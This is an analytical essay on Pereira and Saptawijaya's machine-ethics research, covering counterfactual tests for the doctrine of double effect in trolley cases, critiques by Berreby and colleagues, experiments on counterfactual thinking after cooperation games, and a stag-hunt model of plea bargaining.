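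In *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, Pereira and Saptawijaya distinguish an individual realm from a collective one. In the individual realm, they use logic programs to model how one agent represents a moral situation and reasons about it. In the collective realm, they use evolutionary game theory to study how norms arise among many simple agents. They report that cooperation becomes more common and more stable when these agents can recognise intentions, make commitments or apologise. Pereira and other colleagues found a similar effect for guilt. If helping cooperation were enough to make an ability a prerequisite for morality, then intention recognition, commitment, apology and guilt would all be prerequisites.

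Some words also mean different things in the two realms. In the population models, an agent recognises an intention by predicting whether its partner will cooperate in the next round, whereas in a court an intention is the purpose behind an act.

The 2016 book seems to claim less for counterfactuals than the later work on law. In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, a condensed version of the book, Saptawijaya and Pereira present counterfactuals as one of several tools, which also include ranking acts by their consequences, reasoning with probabilities and updating a program with new facts or moral rules. They say that a program can also judge permissibility without counterfactuals, by ruling out forbidden acts and then choosing the best of the rest.

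### Means and side effects

Pereira and Saptawijaya use counterfactuals mainly to apply the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. Under this doctrine, an act that does both good and harm may be permissible if the harm is a side effect, but not if the harm is the means to the good.

Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one case, an agent can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the other, the agent can push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, so that his body stops it. Either act kills one person and saves five, but the doctrine permits only diverting the trolley.

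In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, Pereira and Saptawijaya test whether a harm was a means or a side effect by asking whether the agent would still have reached its goal if the harm had not occurred. If not, the harm was a means and the act is impermissible. If so, the harm was a side effect. The later work on law is more cautious about intention, saying only that a harm the agent could not do without "might have been intentional".

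To run the test, they adapt a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, leaving out his probabilities. Their logic programs consist of facts and rules. A rule has the form "A ← B", which means "A is true if B is true", and anything that no fact or rule supports counts as false. A simplified version of one of their programs covers the diverting case:

- five survive ← trolley on side track
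- trolley hits man ← trolley on side track, man on side track
- trolley on side track ← agent diverts trolley
- man on side track

The steps are as follows.

1. **Infer the background facts.** The trolley hit the man and the five survived. The only explanation available in the program is that the agent diverted the trolley, so this becomes a fact.
2. **Impose the change.** An added condition blocks the rule that makes the trolley hit the man. Everything else stays the same, including the agent's act.
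3. **Derive the result.** The trolley is still on the side track, so the five still survive. The man's death was a side effect, and diverting the trolley is permissible.

The second step is needed because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so without an imposed change every counterfactual would be true.

Pereira and Saptawijaya don't give a counterfactual program for the footbridge, but the same method works with these rules:

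- five survive ← trolley hits man
- trolley hits man ← man on main track
- man on main track ← agent pushes man

The first step now yields the fact that the agent pushed the man. The second step sets "the trolley hits him" to false, although he is still on the track. Nothing else in the program can save the five, so they die. Harming the man was therefore the means of saving them, which makes pushing him impermissible.

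The two authors find the same contrast in two wartime cases. Bombers who destroy a military target and kill civilians nearby would still have ended the war if the civilians had lived, but bombers who kill civilians to terrorise the enemy into surrender would not have.

### What the test leaves to the programmer

The verdict depends on what the agent knows. In an example by Saptawijaya and Pereira, an agent diverts the trolley on a foggy day, believing that the side track is straight. When the fog lifts, the agent sees that the track loops back towards the five and that only the man's body stopped the trolley. Applied with this knowledge, the test classifies his death as a means to saving the five. The agent can still defend its decision because the act was permissible given what it knew at the time.

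Pereira and Saptawijaya run the test from the acting agent's viewpoint, not an observer's. A court would have to find out what the defendant knew and wanted before using the test, which is often the hard part of judging intention.

The verdict also depends on which moral doctrine is applied. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite a study in which 56 percent of respondents thought it permissible to divert the trolley onto a looping track, although the doctrine of double effect forbids it. The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed a doctrine of triple effect, which allows it by distinguishing acting in order to cause a harm from acting because the harm will occur.

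To model Kamm's view, Pereira and Saptawijaya also ask whether the trolley would still have hit the man if nobody had pushed him. If he was already standing on the loop, the trolley would still have hit him, and diverting it is permissible. If the agent also had to push him there, the trolley would not have hit him otherwise, and both doctrines forbid the plan. Counterfactual reasoning can establish what the man's death contributed, but the programmer has to decide which contributions make an act wrong. Pereira and Saptawijaya say they are not defending either doctrine.

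### Double effect without the counterfactual test

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, criticised an earlier model of the trolley problem that Pereira and Saptawijaya published in 2007. The model used no counterfactuals, and its rules explicitly specified whether each killing was intentional. The programmer had therefore done the moral reasoning in advance, and each new case needed a new program.

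The counterfactual test answers part of this criticism. The programs above derive whether a death is intentional from their causal rules, without a rule that labels it directly. But the programmer still has to write the causal rules for each case.

Berreby and colleagues also reject the idea that one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. In their example, Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy would have broken it if she hadn't thrown.

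Backups of this kind also cause problems for Pereira and Saptawijaya's test. Suppose an agent on the footbridge knows that a barrier further along would stop the trolley, but pushes the man anyway. The five would have survived even if the trolley had not hit him, so the test classes his death as a side effect and wrongly counts this pointless killing as permissible.

Berreby and colleagues' program traces chains of events. An act is impermissible if, for example, it causes a bad event that prevents another bad event. Pushing the man causes a collision that prevents the collision with the five, so it is impermissible. Diverting the trolley prevents the collision with the five directly, and the death on the side track prevents nothing. The program also compares the numbers of people affected, so diverting the trolley is impermissible if it would kill five to save one. Pereira and Saptawijaya's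 test would allow this, because the five deaths would still be a side effect.

This program shows that a machine can apply double effect without the three-step procedure, but it does not remove counterfactuals altogether. Berreby and colleagues write that a model of prevention must represent what could have happened but did not. One of their conditions is meant to ensure that the prevented event would otherwise have occurred. They meet it by following possible causal links, without running a second version of events. Pereira can fairly reply that a machine still needs some information about what would have happened, even if it computes that information differently.

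### From cooperation to morality

The intention test and the population rule each change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Under the population rule, a counterfactual learner imagines having made the other choice and compares the two payoffs to get a probability of switching. The intention test keeps the agent's act and removes only the harm to reach a moral verdict. The test uses no payoffs but requires the causal steps from act to goal, which the learner doesn't need to know, so a machine that can do one of these calculations can't necessarily do the other.

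The 2019 model therefore gives the prerequisite claim little support. In the model, comparing their own payoffs helps agents coordinate under some conditions. But counterfactual learning is not necessary for cooperation, because imitators can also sustain it once enough of them contribute. It is not sufficient either, because two counterfactual learners who respond strongly to their payoffs nearly always end up hunting hares.

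Cooperation isn't the same as morality. The agents in the model consider only their own payoffs, and the mathematics would be the same if they were cooperating on a robbery. Pereira and his co-authors acknowledge this in their work on law, where they mention the Mafia and describe counterfactual thinking as purely instrumental and equally available to selfish agents.

In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya suggest an extension that would bring the two uses closer together. After a wrong occurred, an agent would search for something it could have done to prevent it. Like the counterfactual learner, the agent would be reconsidering its own conduct, but to avoid a wrong rather than to raise its payoff. Someone would first have to tell it what counts as wrong.

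### What people imagine after a game

People who have just played a cooperation game do not usually reason like the 2019 learner. In *"If Only" Counterfactual Thoughts about Cooperative and Uncooperative Decisions in Social Dilemmas*, Pighin, Byrne and Tentori tested 551 students in three games. Some played a single round for chocolates, unaware that their partner did not exist. Others read about a student who played.

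The researchers chose the partner's move so that the players they analysed got either the best or the worst possible result. They then asked how things could have been better or worse, and each answer had to begin with "if only". The table gives the answers after a bad result.

| Game | Students in the experiment | Players with a bad result | Players who changed something outside their control | Readers who changed the main character's own choice |
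|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 152 | 44 | 71% | 92% |
| Stag hunt | 156 | 33 | 73% | 68% |
| Chicken | 243 | 33 | 76% | 66% |

In chicken, the worst result comes when both players defect, while in the other two games it comes from cooperating with a defector. In all three, players who imagined a change outside their control nearly always imagined the other player choosing differently. A player who had hunted the stag alone typically wished that the partner had joined in, rather than wishing to have hunted a hare instead. When asked how a good result could have been worse, most players also imagined a change outside their control.

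The payoffs may explain some of this. A lone stag hunter got nothing, but would have received three chocolates by switching, or five if the partner had switched. Players may have pictured the better of these two alternatives. Pighin and colleagues tested whether having chocolates at stake explained the difference between players and readers in the prisoner's dilemma. They gave 33 more readers whatever the main character won, and these readers still tended to imagine the character choosing differently.

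These results count against the 2019 rule as a description of how people think after a game, but a programmer can still make a machine consider its own choices. Pighin and colleagues also point out that thinking about the other player can be useful, because it may lead people to revise their view of how often others cooperate and so to act differently next time. Such learning would differ from the 2019 rule, which holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. The players in their experiments had only one round, so the experiments could not show whether it happens.

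Pereira and Santos cite an experiment with repeated rounds by Parks and colleagues, in which imagining better outcomes made people more cooperative and imagining worse ones made them less so. Counterfactual thoughts may also serve as excuses, since players with bad results reported less regret than readers of a story expected its main character to feel.

### Plea bargaining as a stag hunt

Pereira and his co-authors apply the stag hunt to plea bargaining, in which a suspect confesses in return for a lighter sentence. They imagine two suspects who can each confess to the guilt of both. At present, they say, a second confession earns no extra reward because the first already provides the proof. They propose rewarding joint confessions more generously, since two accounts that confirm each other are stronger evidence. Confessing together would then correspond to hunting the stag. They say their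 results support this reform.

Prosecutors would have to create the payoffs of a stag hunt, however. A hare hunter is safe whatever the other hunter does, but a suspect who stays silent is in trouble if the other confesses. A lone stag hunter gets the worst result, but a suspect who confesses alone often gets a lighter sentence. Prosecutors would therefore have to make a joint confession worth more to each suspect than either a lone confession or joint silence. If two silent suspects each faced a 20 percent chance of ten years in prison, the expected sentence for each would be two years, so the joint deal would have to offer each of them less than two years.

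The results on counterfactual learning would not support the proposal even if the payoffs were right. The 2019 model describes a population whose members revise their choices many times, while two suspects usually decide once. Pereira and his co-authors also illustrate their argument with the two-hunter game, in which learners who respond strongly to payoffs hardly ever hunt the stag together.

Prosecutors could remove the risk of confessing alone more directly, by agreeing to use a confession only if both suspects confess. Neither suspect would then need to predict what the other will do. But two innocent suspects would get the same deal, and the stag hunt doesn't distinguish a true confession from a false one.
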